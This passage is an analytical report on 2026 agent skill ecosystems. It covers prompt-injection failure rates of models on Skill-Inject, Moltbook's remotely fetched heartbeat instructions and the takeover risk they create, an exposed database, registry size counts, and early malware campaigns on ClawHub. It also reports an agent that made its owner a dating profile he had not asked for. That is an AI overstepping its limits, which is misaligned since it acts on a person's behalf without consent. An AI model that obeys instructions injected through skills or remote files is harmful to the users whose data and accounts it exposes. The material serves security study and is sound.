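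OpenAI's own results also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when an attacker addresses GPT-5.6 directly and higher ones when the attack comes through tools and outside content. OpenAI separately uses 596 test prompts to check whether its models follow the Model Spec. It describes these prompts as short conversations that may include tool messages, which makes them very different from a job in which an agent opens a skill partway through and can run shell commands.

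Developers are hard to compare because they publish different information. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave injection scores for GPT-5.2 without breaking them down by where the agent worked or showing how they changed over repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than earlier models but published no absolute attack success rates.

Some resistance probably carries over from web pages to skills, since a model that has learned to be wary of sending passwords to unknown servers may hesitate wherever the instruction appears. Skill-Inject's older results are mixed on this point. When a policy forbade the action, GPT-5.2-Codex carried out 25.9% of the context-dependent instructions, compared with 47.5% for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But without a policy, Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro followed 46.0%, compared with 36.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps partly because the newer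 model is better at completing whatever it attempts.

The newest models in Skill-Inject's published results are GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and the two Gemini 3 models. The benchmark is public, so developers could run it on Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and report results for both the permitted and the forbidden cases. Even a very low failure rate would leave some risk in a popular registry. If Opus 5's 0.2% rate applied to skills, a harmful instruction that reached 10,000 agents once each would still succeed about 20 times.

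## Instruction files that agents download again on a schedule

AIR's skill pointed agents to a web page that the firm later changed. Agents that joined Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, would download instructions from the site every few hours and follow whatever they contained at the time. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened the forum on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities, and it invites people only to watch.

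### How an agent joins Moltbook

Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, quoted the site's files two days after the launch. Joining took four steps:

1. The owner sends the agent the address of a skill file on Moltbook's server and asks it to follow the instructions there.
2. The agent copies that file and three others into its skills folder.
3. The agent registers an account and sends its owner a link, and the owner claims the account by posting on X.
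4. The agent adds an entry to HEARTBEAT.md, a list of recurring tasks that OpenClaw works through at set intervals. If at least four hours have passed since the last visit, the agent is to fetch Moltbook's own heartbeat file, follow it and record the time.

The last step gives whoever controls the site a lasting influence over the agent. Willison hoped the owner would never abuse that influence or lose the site to an attacker.

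*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of the files and found that the site shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Schlicht had already mentioned an interval of about 30 minutes in January, perhaps because OpenClaw's scheduler runs that often by default.

### Three ways to keep an instruction file

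In the simplest arrangement, the user saves a copy of the file once. An agent using a meeting-notes skill saved in March still reads the same words in December. The author's later changes, including corrections, don't reach that copy, so any mistake stays until the user edits it.

If an installed skill updates only on request, the agent keeps using the old version after its author publishes a new one in the registry. When the user runs an update command, a program compares the version numbers and replaces the skill's folder, and the agent reads the new text in its next session. An updater listed on skills.sh can show available updates without installing them. After an update, it sends the user a summary with the old and new version numbers, but these do not show which instructions changed. The user can also schedule it to run every day, so that new versions are installed without anyone deciding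 to accept them.

When a site's owner changes a remote instruction file, each agent downloads the new version on its next visit and follows it, with no separate update needed.

| | Copied file | Update on request | Remote file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the behaviour? | Anyone who can edit the user's files | The author, once the user updates | The site's owner, or an intruder on its server |
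| How many agents? | Those that share the copy | Those whose users update | All that still return |
| How quickly? | By the next session | Days or months, or a day with automatic updates | Within one interval |
| Who would notice? | The person who edits the file | Users who compare versions, and the registry | Almost nobody, unless someone keeps copies |

The time a change needs to spread follows from the interval. If the agents' visits are spread evenly over an interval T and every agent is running, then:

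```text
share of agents with the new text after time t = t / T   (up to t = T)

T = 4 hours:     50% after 2 hours,     100% after 4 hours
T = 30 minutes:  50% after 15 minutes,  100% after 30 minutes
```

Outsiders can easily miss a brief change to an instruction file. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only 12 archived copies of the heartbeat file for the five weeks from 30 January, about one every three days. A version that was online for an hour would probably not be among them.

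Moltbook used both a remote file and copies on the user's disk. Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026), which audits skills on skills.sh, examined a Moltbook skill on 17 February and found instructions to check for new versions and overwrite the local files. It rated this a medium risk because the site could change the agent's core instructions without the user reviewing them.

An agent can visit a site on a schedule without downloading its instructions from that site. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran Moltbook agents every 20 minutes from its own seven-step HEARTBEAT.md. The agents still read strangers' posts, which carried the usual risk of prompt injection, but a change to Moltbook's heartbeat file could not alter their routine.

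### What happened when the files changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues treated six changes to Moltbook's files as natural experiments and compared activity before and after each. They saw no effect from the first, a limit on comments. The other five coincided with large shifts:

| Date | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
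| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | Actions on the first day: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
| 25 February | A puzzle to verify agents, and looser rules on following others | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat file | Posts per day: down 48% |

Some of these effects are much weaker evidence than they look. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83% after 14 February, but their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Those figures imply that total posts there fell by about 80%, so most of the drop would have happened anyway. The last two changes came within days of each other, and their comparison periods overlap.

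The mix of accounts also changed. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) found that 62.8% of all posts over two months were short machine-readable commands, mainly to claim units of a cryptocurrency. On 9 February, the day after the limits on newcomers began, 73,750 accounts posted for the first time and 96% of the day's posts were such commands. Accounts that only claim cryptocurrency have little reason to comment, which could explain much of the fall in first-day activity. Some newcomers also exceeded the limits, since they averaged 3.57 posts on their first day when the rules allowed three.

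The evidence on voting is more convincing. Agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until the site made upvoting an explicit step in the heartbeat checklist. This fits the authors' view that agents carry out the steps in the file they run and neglect advice in reference documents. But they go too far in saying that every Moltbook agent fetches the file every 30 minutes, because owners could write their own schedule and scripts could post without reading any file.

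### The exposed database and the sale to Meta

On 31 January the security company Wiz told Schlicht that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database contained private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens that an outsider could use to post as any agent. Wiz edited a live post to show that outsiders could make changes. Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz's first message.

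An intruder could therefore have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents read. The takeover Willison feared remains possible, but Wiz does not report that anyone altered the skill or heartbeat files.

TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site, and that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. When a company is sold, the buyer gains control of any remote instruction file that agents return to read, although skills that users have already copied do not change. Agents' owners who had trusted Schlicht with that control now had to trust Meta, whether or not they had heard of the sale.

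### Telling agents from people

At first, Moltbook could not check whether an AI had written a post. A person could send the same web request as an agent, and the post would look identical. Even an agent might be following its owner's orders. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and that some owners give their agents much more freedom than others.

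Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by rhythm. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will do so at odd times. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean:

```text
intervals of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours:    mean 4, CoV = 0.09
intervals of 0.2, 0.3, 10 and 5.5 hours: mean 4, CoV = 1.02
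```

Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. A 44-hour shutdown after the breach provided a test, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall, which suggests their owners were paying closer attention.

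Irregular posting is poor evidence that a person is running an account, although regular posting is good evidence of automation. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other causes of irregular posting, such as replies to mentions, repeated attempts after an error and a laptop being switched off. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active lasting accounts were irregular by a similar measure, which also counted comments. One of them had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, far too short for a person.

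Li's method could also misclassify agents because Moltbook changed its own schedule. Suppose an agent posts on every visit, at four-hour intervals for 40 hours and then at half-hour intervals for another 40. Its CoV is 1.24, so Li's rule would class it as human-influenced even though it followed the site's instructions exactly. Li's figures therefore probably overstate the share of accounts that people were prompting, and they do not support a precise estimate of how many agents acted on their own.

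In February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle to verify that users are AI agents, but a person can have a model solve it. *When Agents Talk* describes people who bypassed the verification to run large spam campaigns.

### Why registered agents are a poor measure of size

Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and concluded that the site was largely people running fleets of bots. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* also took the ratio as a sign of heavy centralisation. But the average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner has, because anyone can register accounts in bulk.

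One of the people doing so was Gal Nagli, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Wiz's head of threat exposure. He wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, which reported this when the site showed just over 1.4 million. If those accounts were still in the database, his test made up a third of the total, and the average without them was about 59.

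Zerhoudi and colleagues later found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, all but eight of them to exactly one agent. They concluded that there were no bot farms. That conclusion is too strong, because one person can hold many X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description. Li had also found four closely coordinated Moltbook accounts that produced 32% of all comments. The figures of 88 agents per owner and one agent per owner most likely differ because nobody ever claimed most of the registered accounts.

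The registered total kept rising after the breach, to 2.45 million by about 9 February according to *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026). Counts of activity are far lower:

| What the figure counts | Date | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents shown on the homepage | 30 January | 32,912 | Willison |
| Registered agents | 31 January | 1.5 million | Wiz |
| Registered agents | Around Meta's purchase | 2.8 million | TechRadar |
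| Agents that had ever posted or commented | 29 March | 175,036 | Ayan |
| Of these, agents that had posted ordinary prose | 29 March | 62,779 | Ayan |

Only about one registered agent in 16 had ever posted or commented, and about one in 45 had posted anything other than token commands. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, of 53,809 agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had done nothing in the last two days of the data, which ended on 9 March. That measure can count an agent that posts once a week as inactive. Activity counts also miss agents that fetch the heartbeat file and follow it without posting. Moltbook's server logs would show how many agents return, and so how many a changed file could reach.

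Other agent registers have the same weakness. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for registering agents on blockchains. On Ethereum, 2.6% of the registration transactions created 48.3% of the 32,343 agents.

### The MoltMatch profile

MoltMatch is an experimental dating site where agents create profiles and deal with possible matches for their owners. In February 2026 the press reported that Jack Luo, a computer science student, had discovered that his OpenClaw agent had made him a MoltMatch profile and was screening matches, which he had not explicitly told it to do. He had set up the agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. He said the profile did not reflect him accurately.

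The evidence for this is Luo's own account. It is a good example of the consent gap, since he approved a broad aim and the agent took a personal step he had not considered. But it does not show that a remote file sent the agent to MoltMatch, because his request to try such platforms could have led it there.

The news agency AFP also looked at prominent profiles on the site and found at least one with photographs of a Malaysian model who had not consented. Her pictures were misused, but a person, rather than an agent, may have supplied them. From the two cases, commentators concluded more generally that it becomes hard to say who is responsible when agents with broad access do more than their owners intended. The argument is reasonable, but it is an interpretation, and it is unclear whether the AI model, the site or Luo's own instructions contributed most in his case.

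### Sites for agents in late 2026

Moltbook is still running under Meta's ownership. In June it claimed 2,895,874 registered agents and said people had verified 206,839 (7%) of them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised 7 October) reports about 185,000 active agents, over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Ayan's data from March had nearly as many agents but only 2.2 million posts. The two teams collected their data separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a fairly stable group of accounts kept posting after the rush of newcomers ended.

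New sites keep appearing. ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026) describes The Collectives, a forum with separate rooms for agents, promoted as an improvement on Moltbook. The description dates from 12 October and is machine-written, so it is evidence that someone launched a rival, but it does not show that many agents use it.

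## How many skills there are and how fast the number grew

Published totals of skills for 2026 range from tens of thousands to nearly four million, mainly because they count different things. They are a poor guide to how many skills there are, much as Moltbook's registered accounts were a poor guide to how many agents used the site.

### What the totals count

Suppose the author of the meeting-notes skill keeps it in a public GitHub project. Five teams copy the folder into their own public projects, and three registries list the original. GitHub now holds six SKILL.md files and the registries show three listings, but there is only one distinct skill.

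Each time a computer fetches a skill from a registry, that is one download, and some downloads may come from researchers or security companies copying the whole registry. An install means that a program has put the skill where an agent can find it, so one person with three agents can account for three installs. Active users are people whose agents open the skill and follow it, and there could be far fewer of them than downloads or installs.

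The highest total comes from *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026), which counted 3,797,117 SKILL.md files on GitHub in July 2026. They were in 282,200 public repositories (project folders) belonging to 195,841 accounts. Only 1,877,981 of the files had distinct contents. The true number of files is higher, because GitHub's code search leaves out private projects, inactive ones and most forks (linked copies of whole projects). GitHub estimated that the same search would return about 349,000 files, but the team retrieved more than ten times as many by splitting the search into small ranges of file size.

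A crawl from the same month found 67 times fewer skills. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *@skills* that 56,804 skills "are published today". They found them in 1,133 GitHub repositories indexed by registries such as skills.sh, an average of 50 per repository. Their total presumably leaves out most skills that people keep in their own projects and never submit to a registry.

The SkillsBench paper gives a third total of 2,014,000 skills, from about the end of April. The total combines 234,896 skills found directly on GitHub, 1,773,213 from marketplaces and 5,891 from partners. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each source but not between them, so a skill listed both on GitHub and in a marketplace counts twice. This overlap can inflate the total by at most 240,787, the combined size of the two smaller sources. Copies within the marketplace records could inflate it more, since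 the paper does not explain what it treats as a duplicate. The team could fetch the files of only 767,430 skills, or 38% of the total. Some of the others were in deleted or private repositories.

Older registries were already large in December 2025, when Liu and colleagues collected 27,365 listings from skills.rest and 15,082 from skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, skills not in English, skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, and 7,353 listings whose repositories no longer existed. These dead links made up 17.3% of the crawl two months after Anthropic launched skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) reports another crawl that found 73,193 listings on skillsmp.com a month later. That is nearly five times the site's December count, but the two crawls may have searched it differently.

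| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 42,447 | Listings on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Liu and colleagues |
| December 2025 | 31,132 | The same listings after filtering | Liu and colleagues |
| January 2026 | 73,193 | Listings on skillsmp.com | *Beyond Maliciousness* |
| 16 January | 2,179 | Listings on skills.sh | Ling and colleagues |
| 5 February | 40,285 | Listings on skills.sh | Ling and colleagues |
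| About 30 April | 2,014,000 | Skills from GitHub, marketplaces and partners, with overlaps | Li and colleagues |
| July | 56,804 | Skills in 1,133 GitHub repositories | Yin and colleagues |
| July | 3,797,117 | SKILL.md files in public GitHub repositories | Destefanis and colleagues |
| July | 1,877,981 | Distinct contents among those files | Destefanis and colleagues |

The rows do not form a series, because growth rates are meaningful only when both counts cover the same registry and use the same method. Most of the almost ninetyfold difference between the 42,447 listings from December and the 3.8 million files from July comes from the change of definition.

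### The January burst on skills.sh

skills.sh has the fastest growth on record. Ling and colleagues used the date on which each skill first appeared on the site to count the listings on 16 January and 5 February, 20 days apart:

```text
daily growth  = (end / start)^(1 / days) - 1
              = (40,285 / 2,179)^(1 / 20) - 1    = 15.7%

doubling time = days × ln 2 / ln(end / start)
              = 20 × 0.693 / 2.917               = 4.8 days
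```

At that pace the site would have passed a million listings by the end of February. Yin and colleagues' much lower count from July suggests that it stayed far below that number.

The listings also arrived unevenly. The site gained 8,857 on 25 January alone, nearly a quarter of those added in the 20 days. It added about 2,750 a day in the week around that date and about 1,450 a day over the other 13 days.

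These figures measure how fast skills were added to a directory, which can be much faster than people write them. Vercel had introduced skills.sh only around January, and other registries had listed tens of thousands of skills before then, so many of the new listings were probably older skills. A publisher with a large collection can also add hundreds at once, so a jump of 8,857 in a day does not necessarily mean that thousands of people published something.

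### Growth and slowdown on ClawHub

Researchers have followed ClawHub for longer. The earliest figures come from *Awesome OpenClaw Skills*, a selective list of ClawHub skills published by VoltAgent, an open-source project for building agents. The list's editors give the registry's total each time they revise the list. The later figures come from Xiong and Zhang.

| Date in 2026 | Listings on ClawHub | Source | Doubling time since the previous row |
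|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 5,705 | *Awesome OpenClaw Skills* | |
| 28 February | 13,729 | VoltAgent | 17 days |
| 20 March | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang | 16 days |
| 22 June | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang | About 95 days |
| 14 July | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang | 348 days |

The doubling time of 95 days is approximate because Xiong and Zhang give the interval between their March and June counts as 91 days, but the dates are 94 days apart. The doubling time is 94 days using the 91-day interval and 97 days using the 94-day interval.

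Of the listings visible in June, authors created 26,229 in March, or about 850 a day, and 14,994 in April, or about 500 a day. Together, these make up 63.25% of the June total. A doubling time of 95 days therefore averages very fast growth in March and April with much slower growth from May onwards.

Removals slow the growth further. Between 22 June and 14 July, 1,601 of the June listings disappeared while the total rose by 2,921, so the registry must have gained 4,522 new listings, or about 206 a day. This is roughly a quarter of the rate in March. Skill authors were still publishing steadily, and the 348-day doubling time slightly overstates the slowdown.

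The newest count is 85,130, from *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (November 2026), which gives no date for its crawl. At the early-summer net rate of 133 listings a day, ClawHub would have reached that number on 19 November. The crawl must have been earlier to leave time for the analysis, so if the two teams counted in the same way, growth has probably picked up somewhat since July.

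### Counts of ClawHub that disagree

That condition matters because three teams counted ClawHub's skills in March and reached very different totals. Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, collected 26,502 skills up to 18 March by paging through the public listings. Xiong and Zhang's total for 20 March was 33,399. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) used data from ClawHub's public mirror on GitHub that month and found 48,682. Two days of new listings cannot explain the gap between the first two totals. The mirror may have kept files from skills that the registry no longer showed, but none of the papers compares its total with the others.

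Xiong and Zhang reconstructed their March figure because their June crawl overwrote most of the March records. They counted the June listings created by 20 March and added the older records that survived. Any skill that disappeared between the two dates and left no record would be missing, which would make the March total too low and the growth after it look too fast. If the true March total was 48,682, ClawHub's doubling time up to June was between 200 and 270 days, depending on which day in March that total is from.

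The listings visible in June give some support to the lower figure. Of these, 31,031 dated from 20 March or earlier. If authors created the March listings at an even rate, about 16,900 of the 31,031 were from March and about 14,100 were from before March. That is close to the 13,729 that VoltAgent's list gave for the end of February.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) found 66,157 public skills on 20 April, more than Xiong and Zhang found two months later. By the same rough method, only about 50,000 of the June listings existed then. About 16,000 skills would have had to disappear by 22 June, at more than three times the removal rate seen in early summer. ClawHub may have carried out a large clean-up in May, or the April crawl may have included entries that the June crawl left out.

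If both counts are correct, the registry doubled in one month and then did not grow until June. In Xiong and Zhang's data alone, it grew quickly until some time in April and slowly after that. In all the sources, growth was much faster in spring than in summer, but the data are not precise enough to give an exact doubling time for the months in between.

The SkillsBench paper's daily series peaks at 33,692 skills on 7 April. Li and colleagues did not know when each skill was written, so they used the date of the latest change to its repository. A skill written in January counts towards 7 April if its repository was last updated that day. In any such series, active projects cluster near the date of collection, which in this case was about three weeks after the peak. The series is good evidence that very many repositories with skills were active in early April, but weak independent evidence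 that authors wrote more skills then than in March.

The paper also gives a total of 37,000 for January. The rise to two million shows a growth rate only if both totals came from the same sources, which the paper does not establish.

### OpenClaw's popularity and the growth in listings

The burst on skills.sh coincided with a surge of interest in OpenClaw. The harness was gaining a few hundred GitHub stars a day in mid-January. It gained 10,543 on 25 January, the record day for new listings, and 25,432 the next day. By 5 February the daily gain had dropped to 1,718, and new listings on skills.sh had also slowed. Ling and colleagues suggest that a wave of public attention encouraged people to publish skills and to try software that uses them.

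This is plausible, but the evidence is a single burst over three weeks. Many things in the AI industry rose and fell in those weeks, and any of them would match the curve of new listings about as well. skills.sh was also new and served many harnesses, so it could have filled quickly without OpenClaw. The order of events doesn't settle the question, because the two peaks were only a day apart and the interest may have begun before either.

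ClawHub is a better test because it was built for OpenClaw. It had only 5,705 listings on 7 February, and its busiest month was March. If attention alone led people to publish, its busiest days should have been in late January too. The later peak is evidence against an immediate effect, but not a delayed one. Someone who heard of OpenClaw in January might have needed several weeks to install it, find something it could not do and write a skill for it.

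Activity in the OpenClaw project fits the delayed version. In March, users and developers reported problems or made requests 11,211 times and proposed 16,859 changes to the code, the highest monthly figures for both. ClawHub also peaked that month. Commits, the changes that developers record, did not peak until May, when they reached 16,832, and they fell to 7,124 in June. The same people probably often use a program and write its skills, so these measures may rise together without either causing the other.

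Ling and colleagues recorded how often users installed each skill on each harness, so their data could help test whether OpenClaw caused the January burst. If it did, the skills that appeared on 25 January should have an unusually high share of their installs on OpenClaw. The team did not report this comparison, or how many publishers supplied the 8,857 listings.

### Duplicates and bulk publishing

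Nearly half the listings on skills.sh share a name with at least one other listing. Names that occur twice account for 18.7% of all listings, names that occur five to nine times for 14.3%, and names that occur ten to 49 times for 8.8%. A few names appear more than 100 times, which Ling and colleagues attribute to repeated posting or automatic publication from templates.

Names are a rough measure, since two authors can each write a "code-review" skill without copying. The GitHub data avoid this problem by comparing contents:

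```text
surplus copies = 1 - distinct contents / files
               = 1 - 1,877,981 / 3,797,117 = 50.5%
```

Half of all SKILL.md files on GitHub therefore add nothing new. This is a minimum, because a copy with one changed word counts as distinct. The copies inflate the number of skills, but they are also some of the best evidence that people want the skills, since copying a file can be a sign of use. Developers often share a skill with coworkers by placing its folder in their project, and Destefanis and colleagues describe such copying as the usual way to reuse skills.

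Bulk publishing also inflates the registries. VoltAgent's editors kept 3,009 of ClawHub's 5,705 skills (53%) on 7 February, but only 5,366 of 13,729 (39%) three weeks later. Their first reason for leaving skills out is possible spam from bulk accounts. The share they kept may have fallen because more of the new skills were spam, or because the editors could not keep up with the registry.

Most publishers are less prolific. The March mirror of ClawHub had 17,130 authors, with an average of 2.8 skills each. *Beyond Maliciousness* found an average of 4.1 on skillsmp.com and 1.7 in a sample of ClawHub skills. The ClawHub sample left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, so it may have missed many of the bulk accounts.

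### What the skills are for

Programming dominates the registries. Ling and colleagues had a language model sort the skills on skills.sh into 20 categories, which they combined into six fields. They also published the average number of installs per skill in each category. Multiplying these averages by the number of skills gives each field's share of all installs:

| Field | Share of listings | Share of installs | Average installs per listing |
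|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 54.6% | 50.0% | 140 |
| Content creation | 12.1% | 16.8% | 213 |
| Productivity tools | 11.3% | 9.3% | 126 |
| Data and analytics | 10.6% | 6.9% | 100 |
| Utilities and other | 6.6% | 3.8% | 89 |
| Information retrieval | 4.8% | 13.1% | 421 |

Information retrieval and content creation have the most installs relative to the number of skills on offer. The 567 web search skills average 1,268 installs each, while the 9,664 skills for software infrastructure, the largest category, average 114. Ling and colleagues attribute the difference to the work involved in writing the skills, since a search skill needs a connection to an outside service that someone has to maintain, whereas a programmer can easily turn a familiar routine into a skill.

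A few very popular skills could have the same effect by raising the average in a small category. The install counts also come from a site that had received nearly half its listings in the week around 25 January. Most of those skills had been listed for less than two weeks, so a category with many recent arrivals would look unpopular.

The mix of skills varies between registries. Hu and colleagues sorted ClawHub skills by keyword and placed just over 30% under developer tools. The next largest category had 12.1%. Product work, design and marketing together made up another 25.5%. This mix fits OpenClaw's wider audience, but the gap between 30% and 55% is partly due to the methods used, because a keyword search and a language model can classify the same skill differently.

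Hu and colleagues also grouped 17,499 English and 3,882 Chinese skills by the wording of their titles and summaries. The English skills tended to offer general technical abilities, such as controlling a browser or connecting to another program. The Chinese skills were more often for a particular job, such as making videos, running social media accounts or following the stock market. Studies that leave out non-English skills, as Liu and colleagues' did, will miss some of this variety.

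The share of skills that include code varies by source. On the March mirror of ClawHub, 44.3% of skills contained executable code, while only 14.6% of those in a GitHub sample discussed below came with scripts. Li and colleagues found that 59.9% of the skills they could fetch consisted of a single SKILL.md file. A typical skill is a page or two of text.

### Downloads and installs

ClawHub's download counters totalled 62,342,228 on 22 June. The average listing had 957 downloads and the median 515. The table shows how the downloads were spread, with averages calculated from the shares Xiong and Zhang report.

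| Listings, ranked by downloads | Share of all downloads | Average per listing |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 21.36% | 20,400 |
| Next 9% | 25.57% | 2,700 |
| Next 15% | 17.44% | 1,100 |
| Next 25% | 16.84% | 640 |
| Bottom half | 18.79% | 360 |

The most downloaded tenth of ClawHub's listings accounts for 46.93% of all downloads. Xiong and Zhang give a Gini coefficient of 0.528, where 0 would mean that every listing has the same number of downloads and a value close to 1 would mean that a single listing has them all.

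The less popular half of the skills in the table, about 32,600 listings, averages 360 downloads each. This is surprising because thousands of abandoned or duplicate skills would be expected to have almost none. More than three quarters of all skills on ClawHub have neither a star nor a comment, so it is hard to believe that hundreds of people chose each skill in the less popular half.

Automatic copying would explain it. Xiong and Zhang's crawl fetched the files of every listing, and other research teams, security companies and mirror sites do the same. If ClawHub counts these requests as downloads, each complete copy could add one to every skill, and a few hundred copies over several months would give even an unwanted skill a few hundred downloads. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the median of 515 is a poor measure of how many people wanted a typical skill, and real demand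 is more concentrated than it appears in the table.

Hu and colleagues found that in March most skills had between 30 and 60 downloads, and fewer than 10% had more than 1,000. Three months later the median was about ten times as high, even though about half the listings were newer than the March data and so had been available for less time.

Installs should be closer to real use, but the available figures are hard to compare because ClawHub and skills.sh evidently count different things. ClawHub had recorded just over 150,000 installs by mid-March, about six per skill. The averages for skills.sh imply about 6.2 million, or 153 per listing, by 5 February, when the site was only a few weeks old. The skills.sh figures add up installs on every harness, so a person who installs a skill for several agents may be counted several times. Xiong and Zhang left ClawHub's install figures out of their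 analysis because the data that reach the registry undercount installs.

### How authors maintain their skills

A skill can go out of date when the program it describes changes. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied how often authors revise their skills. They found 296,051 likely skills in 196,970 GitHub repositories that had some stars and recent activity up to 23 April 2026. They kept only skills with more than three commits, so that each had a history to analyse. After removing duplicates, they had 84,200 skills and 750,898 commits.

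Of these, 58.5% had fewer than five changes after their creation, and 4% had more than 20. The team concludes that most skills receive limited maintenance. Its selection makes the conclusion stronger than the figure suggests, because it had already left out the skills that authors hardly ever changed. If the excluded skills all had fewer than five changes, the share among the original 296,051 is:

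```text
kept for analysis:          84,200 / 296,051           = 28.4%
fewer than five changes:    71.6% + (28.4% × 58.5%)    = 88%
```

The 88% is approximate because some of the excluded files were duplicates. Skills with few revisions have not necessarily been neglected, since many were only weeks old in April, and a short skill for writing meeting minutes may need no changes for years.

Huang and colleagues also report that 83.1% of the gaps between one change to a skill and the next lasted less than a week, and only 6% lasted more than a month. The study counts a gap only if another change ends it, so these figures don't necessarily mean that authors keep their skills up to date. If an author worked on a skill for three days in January and then abandoned it, the data would include a few short gaps but not the months without changes. The result fits the team's own interpretation that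 authors make quick corrections soon after they publish and then mostly stop.

The skills that authors revise most are usually tied to a particular software project, so someone has to update them when the project changes its commands or folder layout. Of the skills with more than 20 changes, 86.9% came with extra documents, scripts or other files.

To learn what authors change, the team had a language model label each edit to 5,628 of the most active skills. About half the edits improved a skill that already worked, for example by adding missing detail. That half includes edits meant to help agents find the skill (9.4% of all edits), which is consistent with models relying on descriptions to choose which skills to open. Authors paid less attention to handling errors. Only 35.2% of skills include steps for checking the result, and only 49.6% explain how to recover from a failure.

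The labels matched human judgement for 82% of the types of change and 84% of the reasons, which is good enough for broad patterns. However, the human check covered 404 commits from only 27 skills.

In a smaller security test, the team identified 876 commits meant to make a skill safer and ran two scanners on the versions before and after each commit. The number of serious warnings fell after 15.2% of the commits with one scanner and 10.8% with the other. Most commits left the number unchanged, and some raised it. The test cannot distinguish ineffective changes from fixes to problems that the scanners cannot detect.

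Duplication makes maintenance harder, because fixing a skill does not fix its copies. GitHub holds nearly two million surplus copies, so a mistake in a popular skill could remain in some of them long after its author has fixed the original. Huang and colleagues followed each skill only within its own repository, so their study does not show how often corrections reach copies in other repositories.

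### What nobody has counted

None of these sources measures how many people or agents use downloaded skills. The closest figures count people who store or publish them. The 195,841 GitHub accounts with at least one SKILL.md file include authors who never use their own skills and companies whose single account serves hundreds of employees. The count leaves out everyone who installs a skill from a registry and keeps it on a private computer, which is probably what most OpenClaw users do.

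The number of skills on a typical user's agent is also unknown. Yin and colleagues argue that a model can choose reliably only among fewer than 100 installed skills, because every description takes up context and competes with the others. They base this limit largely on other research into how models handle long contexts, and they promote their own protocol, which avoids permanent installation. If they are roughly right, a registry that grows from 30,000 to 80,000 skills gives users more to choose from but hardly increases the number any one agent can use.

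The counts also leave out private skills. Companies write skills for their own procedures and have no reason to publish them, so the public registries may hold a small and unrepresentative share of all skills. Install counts don't measure how long people keep a skill. Someone who tries ten skills and deletes nine still adds ten installs.

The companies and projects that make the harnesses are best placed to fill these gaps. A harness handles the request whenever a model opens a skill, so they could count how many users had an agent open at least one downloaded skill in a given month. SkillsBench recorded when agents opened skills in its test runs, and the same records from ordinary use would show what share of installed skills agents ever read.

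## Harmful skills: recorded attacks and measured rates

Criminals have spread malware through skills in public registries since at least the last week of January 2026. The attacks are fairly well documented because security companies have examined many of the files. Registries count downloads and installs, but nobody has counted the computers on which a harmful skill did damage. Estimates of how common harmful skills are differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mainly because researchers define "harmful" differently.

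### The ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub

In early February 2026 the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 (11.9%) malicious. Koi (2026) attributes 335 of these to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The company wrote its report in the voice of the OpenClaw agent that helped with the audit, but Koi researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding.

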